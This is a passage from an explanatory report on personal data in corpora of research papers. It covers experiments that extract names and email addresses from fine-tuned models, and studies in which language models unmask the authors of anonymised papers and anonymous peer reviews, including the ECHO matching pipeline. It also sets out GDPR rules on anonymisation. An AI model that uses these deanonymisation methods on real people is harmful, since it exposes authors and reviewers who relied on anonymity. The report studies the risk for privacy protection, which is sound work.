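In their 2023 paper *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Nils Lukas and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, had already tested whether removing names prevents this kind of leak. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on court cases, Enron emails and health care reviews, each with and without two defences.

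The first defence was scrubbing. The researchers ran a Flair tagger and Presidio over the text and put a blank label in place of everything either tool marked. The second was differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the model by capping each record's influence on every training update and adding random noise. A number called ε sets the strength of the guarantee. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. The researchers used ε = 8, which permits a factor of almost 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak.

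The table gives the results for a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters trained on court cases.

| Measure | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Names from the training text that the model wrote unprompted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct name for a gap in a sentence | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
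| Correct name out of 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Telling training sentences from new ones (0.5 is guessing) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

Scrubbing prevented more of the measured leaks of names than differential privacy did, but it reduced quality slightly more. Only differential privacy hid whether a sentence had been in the training data. Combining them gave both kinds of protection and, by this measure, reduced quality no more than scrubbing alone.

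Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to remove names from the training text and to find leaked names in the output, so the 0% doesn't show that missed names are harmless. If both taggers missed "Osei" in a judgment, the name would stay in the training text, and the test could also miss it when the model wrote it. The researchers call their results a lower bound for this reason. A fairer test would use text with names marked by hand, but the court cases that Pilán and colleagues labelled were too few for training with differential privacy.

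Differential privacy also protects individual records, so if each paper counts as one record, it limits what a model can learn from any single paper. It does little to protect Brown and Petrova, whose names may appear in hundreds of papers by other authors.

Including one person's address in the training text can also put another person's at risk. Borkar and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on it. They recovered 57 addresses after training on half of the set and 283 after training on all of it. Adding new addresses also made the old ones easier to extract, by a factor of more than seven in one comparison.

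They also found 177 cases in which the model produced an address only after it had trained on later text. When they removed the later text that overlapped with those addresses, mostly through shared names, and trained again, the model produced only 10 of them. The result suggests that filtering out email addresses alone leaves some of the risk. If a model has seen Osei's address once, later papers with similar names may help it produce that address.

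### Author lists, remembered and invented

Authors' names in a corpus may let a model identify who wrote a paper. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dreaming Up Authors* on 9,108 papers from eight fields. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked who wrote it, without letting the models search the web. All three models have newer successors.

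The researchers compared each answer with the true list. With M for the correct names, H for the invented ones and U for the authors left out, the error rate is

(H + U) / (M + H + U).

Suppose a model attributes the paper about night shifts to Jane Young and Ravi Patel. Young is correct, Patel is invented, and Rahimi and Osei are missing. Three of the four names are wrong or missing, so the error rate is 75%.

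All three models had error rates above 98% on papers with at most two citations. The rate fell steadily as citations rose, reaching 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on papers with more than 4,096 citations. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, after controlling for field, year, title length and number of authors.

Of the 1.92 million papers from which the researchers drew their sample, 37% had at most two citations and half had seven or fewer. A model of this kind would therefore rarely be able to name an ordinary paper's authors from its title, even if the corpus kept every byline.

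Citation counts are a proxy for how often a paper appears in training data, which the developers of these models don't publish. To test this proxy, Zhong and colleagues searched two open training corpora for texts containing both a paper's title and its first author's name. They found almost none for papers with few citations and more for highly cited ones. One of the corpora is OLMo 2's, which includes peS2o. Since peS2o has no bylines or reference lists, most of the matches in that corpus probably come from web pages.

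The models usually answered with names anyway, because the instructions asked for a list and gave no way to say "unknown". For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. The rates would probably be lower in a deployed assistant that can decline or search. But invented authors have already appeared in real papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined citations of nonexistent papers and found that the invented titles often came with invented author names.

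A model may hold more information about authors than it can recall. The researchers also gave GPT-4o four complete author lists for each paper, one of them correct. For papers with at most two citations, it chose the correct list 79% of the time after a correction for lucky guesses, although it could almost never name the authors unaided. The result hardly changed when each wrong list differed from the correct one by a single author. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance when a wrong list included a real collaborator of the first author.

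Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models mostly know the names but fail to retrieve them. But GPT-4o could also choose the right list without having seen the paper's byline, if other papers linked one of the authors to the topic. The drop with real collaborators fits this explanation. If it is correct, removing the byline from one paper would do little to stop a model from recognising its authors.

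The test also runs in only one direction. Someone looking for information about a person would start with the name and ask, for example, what Jane Young has written. The error rates for titles don't show how well a model would answer that question.

### Repetition and deduplication

If models remember authors better when their names recur, removing repeated text should reduce memorisation. Lukas and colleagues found that in their fine-tuned models, a name that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. Names that occurred only once sometimes leaked too, except from the models with differential privacy.

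Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from a corpus, has reduced memorisation of text in general. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. It also cites work showing that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies, so corpus builders should look for both.

The evidence that deduplication reduces leaks is weaker for personal details. Maricato compared two versions of Pythia-2.8B, one trained on the Pile and one on a deduplicated copy. The deduplicated version leaked 14.0% of the 500 details and the ordinary one 12.8%. That difference could easily be chance, and the test was too small to detect a reduction of a few points. The deduplicated version also trained on its smaller corpus about one and a half times, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. *Reconstruction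 of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* found no consistent link in fine-tuned medical models between how often a detail occurred and how easily an attacker could recover it.

Part of the reason may be that deduplication usually compares whole documents. It would remove extra copies of Osei's paper collected from a preprint server, a journal and a university repository, but would leave his email address in ten different papers and a citation of Brown and Petrova in three hundred papers.

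Deduplication and email patterns therefore complement each other. Suppose Osei's address is in ten papers and the corpus has three copies of each. If the copies are identical, a pattern that misses the address in one copy will miss it in all three, and deduplication reduces those three occurrences to one. Deduplication still leaves the address in ten different papers, where the pattern can remove it.

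*Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) describes a stricter form of deduplication that removes training examples containing duplicate email addresses. Applied to research papers, this rule would discard most of a researcher's work, because the same contact address usually appears on it for years. Deleting the address and keeping the papers would remove much less text.

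## Naming the author of a paper from its text alone

Even if a corpus builder removed every name and email address from a paper, the remaining text could still point to its authors. Authorship attribution means inferring who wrote a text from its content and style. Researchers have tested it on papers for decades, and large language models have recently become much better at it.

### Attribution before large language models

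In *SMAuC*, Bevendorff, Sauer and colleagues trace the study of authorship to the nineteenth century. Scientific papers are hard to attribute because they are fairly short, follow strict style rules and often mix the writing of several people. Earlier collections held only 400 to about 6,900 papers, so the researchers built one with 3.36 million.

The traditional approach compares a text with samples each candidate wrote alone, but 86% of the 5.66 million authors in the corpus appear only on joint papers. Only 2% have published both alone and with others, which is necessary for picking out one person's style in a joint paper.

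Citations were an easier clue to authorship. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 study by Hill and Provost that identified authors 40% to 45% of the time from citations alone, and later work that identified who wrote 73% of papers from the text and references. Many of the earlier studies gave the software a limited list of candidates or a way to look things up.

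Bevendorff and colleagues did not anonymise the papers in their corpus. They call anonymisation "virtually impossible" because anyone can look up a published paper and find its authors, for example by using the Semantic Scholar IDs in peS2o.

### Papers with the names taken out

Desai and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, tested in late 2026 whether a model can name an author with no candidate list, no web access and no writing samples. They took 120 papers on language processing that had appeared on arXiv between 19 and 22 October 2026, and cleaned them as follows:

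- They deleted the byline, with its names, affiliations and email addresses.
- They deleted the bibliography and the appendices.
- They deleted any section on acknowledgements, funding, author contributions, competing interests or disclosures.
- In the remaining text, they put placeholders in place of email addresses, links, arXiv numbers and any affiliation copied word for word from the byline.

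They kept the in-text citations. In the fictional paper about night shifts, this cleaning would remove twelve of the fifteen names and addresses, including all those of Young, Rahimi and Osei, and leave only "Brown and Petrova (2019)" and Ada Flynn.

The researchers then gave a model the text of one paper at a time and asked who wrote it. The model had to list its evidence, give a name and state its confidence. An answer counted as correct if it named any of the paper's authors.

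Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, named an author of 46% of the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 35%, Gemini 4 Argon for 32%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 23% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 8%. The study used only 120 papers, so the 95% confidence interval for Fable's result runs from about 37% to 55%.

Accuracy varied greatly with how much of the text a person had written. The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to sort the papers. The table gives the percentage of papers for which each model named an author.

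| Pangram's label | Papers | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 85 | 73 | 35 |
| Mixed | 56 | 41 | 25 | 25 |
| AI | 30 | 13 | 10 | 3 |

AI-written prose may hide an author's style, but human-written and AI-written papers could also differ in other ways. For example, if well-known researchers are more likely to write their own papers, the models would do better on human-written papers partly because well-known researchers are easier to identify.

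Language processing is also an easy field for this kind of test, because its researchers publish a lot and much of their writing is online. The 46% figure probably doesn't apply to papers in geology or nursing.

### Recalling a paper or recognising its author

A model can name a paper's authors without recognising their work if its training data included the paper with its byline. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, ran into this problem while preparing an audit of bias in automated peer review. They chose ten papers that the journal PNAS published in early 2025, after the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model could not search the web, but it correctly named who wrote six of them.

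The researchers think the model could identify the authors because preprints, working papers and press coverage had put the titles and authors' names into the training data. When they changed the titles and abstracts, the model could no longer identify the authors. The result therefore measures recall, and it comes from only ten papers in a prominent journal, which are more likely than most to attract press coverage. When Zhong and colleagues tested whether models could recall authors from titles, the models almost always failed on papers with few citations.

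Desai and colleagues reduced the risk that the models had seen the papers in training by using papers that appeared after Opus 5.5's release on 22 September 2026. Opus 5.5 therefore cannot have trained on the published versions. The protection is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released after the papers came out. Its stated training cutoff is June 2026, but the researchers point out that such dates generally don't cover the later stages of training.

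A model could also guess an author just by knowing who works on the topic. To measure this, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only part of the information about the 34 papers that Pangram labelled human-written. They asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem, and told it they were not asking who wrote the paper. When they gave it the full text, they asked for the most likely junior and senior authors.

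| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named an author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords about the topic | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full main text | 76% |

Much of the success comes from how an abstract describes a specific problem, and little comes from the broad topic. The methods, citations and prose in the rest of the text add another 23 points. A corpus that keeps only titles and abstracts, as peS2o does for most of its records, would therefore still reveal many authors in a field like this one.

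### Reviews that nobody had published

Anonymous peer reviews are a cleaner test because a model cannot have read them with their authors' names attached. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, was a programme co-chair of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). With ethics board approval, he ran the models on 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers, without sharing the reviews with his co-authors.

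Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time and Opus 5.5 did so 49% of the time, counting answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct. When the name had to match exactly, Fable 5.2 was right 50% of the time.

Fable's accuracy rose further, from 55% to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews, when it had a list of reviewers to choose from. The list came from the conference's website, which publishes the names of 3,672 reviewers, though some opted out. At most 84% of the reviews were by someone on the list, so Fable identified about nine out of ten of the reviewers who were on it.

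Reviews from other fields were harder to attribute. After the reviewers' names were removed from 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, Fable identified the reviewer for 21% of them. The share rose to 39% when the researchers excluded reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-generated. For reviews from the Nature family of journals, whose reviewers are often prominent, the share was 78%.

Topic is less useful for identifying who wrote a review than who wrote a paper, because a review is about somebody else's work. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and 28% of the time when it saw the review itself.

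### The clues in the text

Self-citation is the most obvious clue to who wrote a paper. The phrase "we extend our earlier model (Young, 2024)" practically names Young as an author. Desai and colleagues compared texts that cite the author's own work with texts that don't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that cite the authors' own work | 72 | 61 | 50 |
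| Papers that do not | 42 | – | 18 |
| Journal reviews that cite the reviewer's own work | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Journal reviews that do not | 17 | 11 | 10 |

The percentages for papers imply that only 18 of them counted as citing the authors' own work. That is surprisingly few, perhaps because an in-text citation such as "Young et al. (2024)" names only the first author. Removing self-citations would help, but Fable named an author of 42 of the 101 papers without a self-citation, about three quarters of its correct answers on papers.

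For the reviews, it is unclear how much of each self-citation the model saw. The researchers say they removed every occurrence of the reviewer's name, but they also count 82 reviews in which the self-citation includes that name.

Most other clues are less direct. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* described himself as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", held a specialist view of the Easterlin paradox, which concerns income and happiness over time, and used British spelling. Very few people fit all three of these indirect identifiers, and Fable named him correctly with 27% confidence.

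The researchers also sorted Fable's explanations for 5,000 of the ICML reviews. Its answers were right more often when it mentioned references to earlier work or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the layout of the review form. A model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe how it reached its answer, but these patterns agree with the self-citation results.

A name tagger misses most of these clues because they contain no names. The table uses invented phrases from a longer version of the fictional paper.

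| Clue | Example | What a name tagger would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and framing | Bayesian reanalysis of reaction times after night shifts | "Bayesian", by mistake |
| Citations of others | Brown and Petrova (2019) | The surnames, but not the year or what the text says about the study |
| Numbered self-citation | our earlier diary study [4] | Nothing |
| A dataset that one laboratory uses | the Northmoor diaries | "Northmoor", if it also masks organisations |
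| Phrasing and punctuation | "arguably", spaced dashes, British spelling | Nothing |

Masking the surnames in citations might still lower the models' accuracy, since Hill and Provost's results show how much citations alone can reveal. Desai and colleagues did not test this. They removed names by section, much as Xu and colleagues did, and left the citations in the body unchanged. The 46% therefore applies to papers that still contain other researchers' names, and the figure for papers cleaned with a thorough tagger is unknown.

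### Choosing between five candidates

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested how much a paper's title and abstract alone reveal about who wrote it. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. The study used more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 and two open models whose training data ends in 2023. For each paper, a model received the title, the abstract and five names, including the paper's last author, and ranked the names by how likely each person was to have written it. Random guessing would put the right name first 20% of the time.

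When the other four candidates worked on similar topics, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first for 42% of papers. Llama 3-70B did so for 40%, or 37% when the researchers used OpenAlex to find closer candidates. Qwen's accuracy rose to 69% when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. Much of the accuracy in that easier test therefore came from knowing each person's broad field, but the models could also sometimes distinguish specialists in the same area.

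The researchers emphasise a comparison with people. Twenty graduate researchers in machine learning judged five papers each and put the true author first in 11% of cases, when guessing would give 20%. The true author was among their top four choices 61% of the time, when guessing would give 80%. They did worse than chance possibly because they gave the same score to several unfamiliar names and the scoring ranked such ties unfavourably. The model's 42% should therefore be compared with the 20% from guessing, which means it did about twice as well as chance, not four times as well as an expert.

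The last author is often senior, so a preference for famous names could also explain part of the result. To check, the researchers used the least-published author as the right answer instead. They counted how often the right name was among the candidates that together held half of the model's confidence, usually about two of the five. This happened 52% of the time for the least-published authors and 54% for the most-published ones. Choosing two names at random would include the right one 40% of the time, so fame is probably not the main explanation, though the margin over chance is modest.

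The test also depends on what the models learned about the five names in training. When the researchers asked models to name authors without a list to choose from, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Those models were older and smaller than Fable 5.2, which can name authors without a list.

### Linking a review to the reviewer's own paper

Large conferences often require authors to review other submissions, so an anonymous review may appear alongside a paper by the same person. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tried to match such reviews to their writers' papers. Conferences keep reviewers' identities secret, so they used F1000, a publisher whose reviewers sign their reports. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the reviews and found 298 whose writers had also published a paper there around the same time.

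Their system, ECHO, works in three steps:

1. It collects the papers from the same research area and period, a median of 414 per review, each with its authors' published reply to reviewers.
2. It compares the review with each paper and reply on 46 measures of similarity in meaning, vocabulary and writing style, and combines them into a ranking.
3. A large language model reads the review beside each of the top 20 candidates and scores how likely the same person is to have written both.

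ECHO ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of reviews, compared with 0.5% for a random ranking. With GPT-6 Astra in the third step, this rose to 56.4%. The highest possible score was 67.4%, because the right paper was not among the top 20 for the other reviews.

Linking a review to a paper by the same person narrows the possible reviewers from hundreds of people to that paper's authors, though the link alone doesn't name the reviewer. Many conferences publish those authors' names later.

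Both content and style contributed. ECHO ranked the right paper first for 28.9% of reviews using only content measures, and for 24.8% using only style measures. The second figure is too high as a measure of style alone, because the language model in the third step still read the full texts.

A stricter test of style is closer to what a corpus builder might do. The researchers replaced citations, links, formulas, numbers, email addresses and technical terms with placeholders, leaving only ordinary words, punctuation and sentence structure. This removes far more than a name tagger would. A simple style comparison of the masked text still put the right paper in the top ten for 19.5% of reviews, compared with 5.3% by chance.

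The risk at a conference could be higher or lower than in the test. A large conference has thousands of submissions, compared with 414 in the test. Its replies to reviewers usually come from the whole team, while each F1000 reply in the test came from the reviewer in question, which made the style easier to match.

### Confidence and familiarity

A model that is often wrong is much more useful to somebody trying to unmask an author if its confidence shows which guesses are likely to be right. Desai and colleagues pooled the results for papers, journal reviews, short stories and Reddit comments, and Fable's overall accuracy was 27%. On the quarter of texts where it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

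These answers were correct on 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.22 of all texts, which is about four fifths of the model's correct answers. On the remaining texts it was right only about 7% of the time. It was wrong with a stated confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence averaged 43%, but it was right 5% of the time, so stated confidence is reliable only for some models.

The best predictor of accuracy was the model's familiarity with the person. To measure this, the researchers gave each model only a name and asked it to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable identified the author of none of the reviews by ICML reviewers it rated 0, and of 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3.

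For papers, the researchers used the rating of the best-known author. Opus 5.5 knew at least one author of 101 of the 118 papers it answered. It named an author for 38% of those 101 and for 3 of the other 17. A paper with five authors gives a model five chances to recognise somebody, so a doctoral student's paper may be easy to attribute if the supervisor is famous, because the supervisor's name leads to the student.

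Fable's familiarity with a person also seems to depend more on how often their name occurs in suitable training text than on how eminent they are. For the ICML reviewers, the researchers counted how often each name appeared in the Dolma corpus near the name of a major machine-learning conference. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with Fable's success on that person's reviews, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the person had published and 0.11 for citations. The 0.31 correlation is weak, and Dolma is only a stand-in for Fable's training data, which is not public.

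Little-known people are easier to identify from their writing than the averages suggest. On Reddit comments by accounts only slightly familiar to Fable, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, the extra effort made almost no difference.

### Rewriting as a defence

An author can try to hide their identity by having a language model rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite every text twice, asking it to make each author's style harder to identify while keeping the content and meaning. They then tested two models on the rewritten texts. The table gives the percentage of authors that the models named, averaged over the two rewrites.

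| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| Journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Unpublished reviews by six volunteers | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |

Rewriting protected the volunteers' reviews much better than the papers. A paper's problem, methods, results and citations all survive a rewrite, and they run to thousands of words. The researchers did not test the rewritten texts on Fable 5.2, which would probably have identified more of the authors.

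Wang and Luo measured the same effect in bits, separately for content and style. One bit is enough to halve the number of candidates, so identifying one paper among 414 takes log₂ 414 ≈ 8.7 bits. In the original reviews, content supplied 1.12 bits on average and style 0.43. After a heavy rewrite into neutral academic English, content still supplied 1.09 bits, while style fell to 0.17.

ECHO's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 20.5% after the heavy rewrite. It fell almost as far, to 22.1%, after a light rewrite that only improved grammar and clarity, although the bits for content and style had hardly changed. The language model in the third step may therefore rely on exact wording that the similarity measures don't capture. The attack stayed the same in these tests, but an attacker who expected rewritten reviews could adapt it.

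Rewriting a whole corpus would cost far more than running a name tagger. Desai and colleagues put the cost of having Argon judge 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words, at about $11. If rewriting costs the same per word, 40 million papers of 4,000 words would cost about

40,000,000 × (4,000 / 751) × $0.0112 ≈ $2.4 million,

compared with the earlier estimate of $1,000 for Presidio. The rewritten papers might also contain new mistakes, and this evidence suggests that many of their authors would still be identifiable.

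Model developers could also train models to refuse to name authors. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers ran it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compared with only 14 through the ordinary programming interface. The same model can therefore be much more cautious in one setting than another. Refusals also offer no protection against open models that people run themselves.

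### Would removing names from all training text help?

These experiments test whether someone can identify a paper's author after its names have been removed. Corpus builders instead need to know whether removing names from all of a model's training text would stop it from learning which name goes with which style or topic. None of the studies tested this, because their models were trained on text that presumably contained names.

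Removing names would probably help. A model can answer "Jane Young" only if it has seen that name, and it can connect the name to sleep research only if the two appeared together. The familiarity ratings and the counts in Dolma fit this explanation. Cohen and colleagues trained models on text with placeholders instead of names, and those models could answer almost no factual questions from memory, although the researchers did not test them on authorship.

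Names would have to be removed from much more than papers. peS2o drops most bylines, but models trained on it also train on web pages, code and conference programmes that link the same people to the same topics. A tagger that catches 87% of mentions would leave many of those links in place, especially for people with rare names. Fable's results on slightly familiar Reddit accounts suggest that a few remaining mentions may be enough for a strong model to identify an author.

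Even removing every name and email address from the training text would not prevent attribution by comparison. ECHO's second step measures how similar two texts are, which requires no names, and that step alone ranked the right paper first for 26.5% of reviews. Someone with an anonymous text and a set of signed papers could do the same with a model trained on text without names, because the names are on the papers.

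Researchers could separate the two effects by training one model on papers with names and another on the same papers with placeholders, then giving both the same anonymous texts. Each model would first try to name the author from memory, then try to pick the author from a set of signed writing samples. If removing names works as expected, the model trained with placeholders should fail the first task. Comparing the two models on the second task would show whether names also help a model learn to recognise an author's style.

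## Data protection law and credit to authors

European data protection law requires a corpus builder to have a reason to keep a living person's name, but if the name is in a byline, copyright licences and American copyright law may also require a reason to remove it.

### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the collection, storage and publication of personal data. Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and there is no general exception for details that people have published themselves. Jane Young's name and email address on the fictional paper about night shifts are therefore personal data. Thomas Bayes's name isn't, because the GDPR does not apply to data about dead people.

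The GDPR clearly applies to PleIAs, the Paris company behind Common Corpus. It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, because it covers organisations with no base in the EU only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor those people's behaviour.

Pseudonymised data are personal data that nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information, such as a list matching codes to names. The holder must keep that information separately and protect it. Anonymous data do not relate to an identifiable person, and the GDPR does not apply to them. Most of what engineers call anonymised text is at best pseudonymised.

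Recital 26, an explanatory passage that VeraSafe's *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data* reproduces, gives the test for whether a person is identifiable. The test considers all the means that the data's holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. Korff (2025), replying to a regulators' consultation, quotes a stricter-sounding version, under which a person counts as unidentifiable only if identifying them would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant in practice.

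The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. Under the draft, a person is identifiable, even without a name, if somebody can distinguish them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. The EDPB (2026) also wants anonymity assessed separately for each organisation, since one may have means of identification that another lacks. According to the law firm Freshfields, the factors in the draft include how unique the data are, foreseeable technology, and legal barriers to re-identification.

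### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The EU's highest court has supported the idea that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to them.

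The SRB passed some of the coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the commenters that it might. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, found that this broke the rules. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the lower court's ruling in September 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

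Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) sets out the main holdings:

- The comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions.
- The SRB had to judge its duty to name recipients from its own position when it collected the comments, and the SRB could identify everybody.
- Whether coded data are personal for somebody else depends on the context. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.

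The judgment concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation's definitions match the GDPR's, so the court's reasoning applies to both.

The point about opinions matters for papers. After this ruling, a builder would have only a weak argument that a paper about nurses' reaction times relates to the nurses and not to its authors, at least for the discussion section, where the authors give their own views. It is less clear whether a table of reaction times relates to the authors.

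### A corpus of papers without names

The SRB kept its list of names private, but the equivalent list for published papers is on the open web. The table applies the test to the fictional paper.

| What somebody holds | What identifying a person takes | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| The whole paper | Reading the byline | Personal data |
| The text with its Semantic Scholar ID, as in peS2o | One database query | Personal data |
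| The text and title without the ID | A web search for the title | Personal data |
| The text with numbered placeholders and no title | A web search for a sentence without names | Personal data |
| Unpublished diaries under code numbers, with the list of names locked up at Northmoor | The list, or inside knowledge of the nurses | Pseudonymised for the laboratory, possibly anonymous for others |

None of the published versions is likely to be anonymous to anyone with an internet connection. They probably don't count as pseudonymised either, because the information that reveals the names is neither kept separately nor protected. CuratorKIT discards the pairs of real and false names after each sample, but this would not change either conclusion, because the original paper also reveals the real names.

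Whether a text is legally anonymous also depends on the available technology, and the strongest language models can often name an author from the text alone. An old paper that no database has indexed might qualify as anonymous, but a dataset builder would have to check each paper individually.

Removing names can help a builder comply with the GDPR. It reduces the amount of personal data in the corpus and the harm if something goes wrong, but it doesn't exempt the corpus from the law.

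### When a model counts as anonymous

A model trained on the corpus does not store papers as files, so whether the model is anonymous is a separate question. The EDPB addressed it in Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* quotes the central finding, that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

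According to slides by the EDPB (2025), a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anybody could extract the personal data used to create it or obtain such data by querying it. Relevant evidence includes the choice of sources, how the developer cleaned and reduced the data, the training method, and measures that control the model's output. A name filter therefore counts as evidence, as do extraction tests.

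The "very unlikely" standard has no numerical threshold. Pythia-6.9b, which returned about a fifth of the email addresses in one test, would probably fail it, but it is less clear whether a model that returns 1% would.

The opinion also covers models whose developers broke the law during training. If the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and the earlier breach does not affect the lawfulness of that use. The developer would still be answerable for the breach. This exemption for later use gives developers a strong reason to try to make the model anonymous even if they cannot anonymize the corpus.

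### Legal grounds for using names anyway

A builder who holds personal data needs a legal ground for it. Asking millions of authors for consent is impractical, so the usual ground is legitimate interest, which the EDPB accepts for training if the developer passes three steps. For the fictional paper they might go as follows:

1. **The interest must be legitimate.** Building a model that can read scientific papers probably qualifies.
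2. **The data must be necessary for it.** The text of the paper is. Osei's email address isn't, because a model learns nothing about night shifts from it.
3. **The interest must not be outweighed by the person's rights.** Authors expect readers to cite them. They may not expect a company to train on their names, and a participant such as Ada Flynn has even less reason to expect it.

Removing contact details and participants' names therefore improves the builder's position at steps 2 and 3. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists anonymisation, pseudonymisation, differential privacy and respect for websites that refuse scraping among the safeguards.

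The GDPR makes some allowances for scientific research. Article 89 requires safeguards, which can include pseudonymisation, and researchers must use data that no longer identify anybody if they can do their work that way. Researchers who did not get the data from the people concerned may also skip informing each of them if that would take disproportionate effort. Contacting every author in peS2o would be hard, and harder still for a builder who had deleted the email addresses.

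Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including academic expression. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* calls for exemptions where they are necessary for that purpose. These exemptions plainly suit Jane Young, who could hardly write a paper without naming Brown and Petrova. They are a much poorer fit for a company that copies forty million papers, because copying them is not expression. The details depend on each country's law, so the answer could differ between France and Germany.

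### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* describes three sentences that the package would add to the definition of personal data. In effect, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use.

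The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposed definition of personal data. EDPS Wojciech Wiewiórowski said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states also rejected it. The Council of the EU's June 2026 working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, argued that such a definition would make the law depend on each organisation's capabilities and fragment its application.

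The same paper proposed a new Article 29a, which would write the SRB ruling into the GDPR without changing the definition. Later that month, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to someone who can identify the people in it.

This dispute matters less for published papers than it seems. Even the Commission's narrower definition depends on what an organisation could reasonably do to identify someone, and any organisation can search the web for a paper's title. The change would have mattered far more for hospital notes or customer records, where outsiders have nothing to compare the text with.

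Two other parts of the package would affect corpora of papers more. One is a definition of scientific research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) says it would be the first in the operative part of any EU law. The other would let organisations that already hold personal data reuse them more freely for research, without having to inform the people concerned. A repository turning its own papers into a corpus could benefit, as could a company if the definition covers commercial model training.

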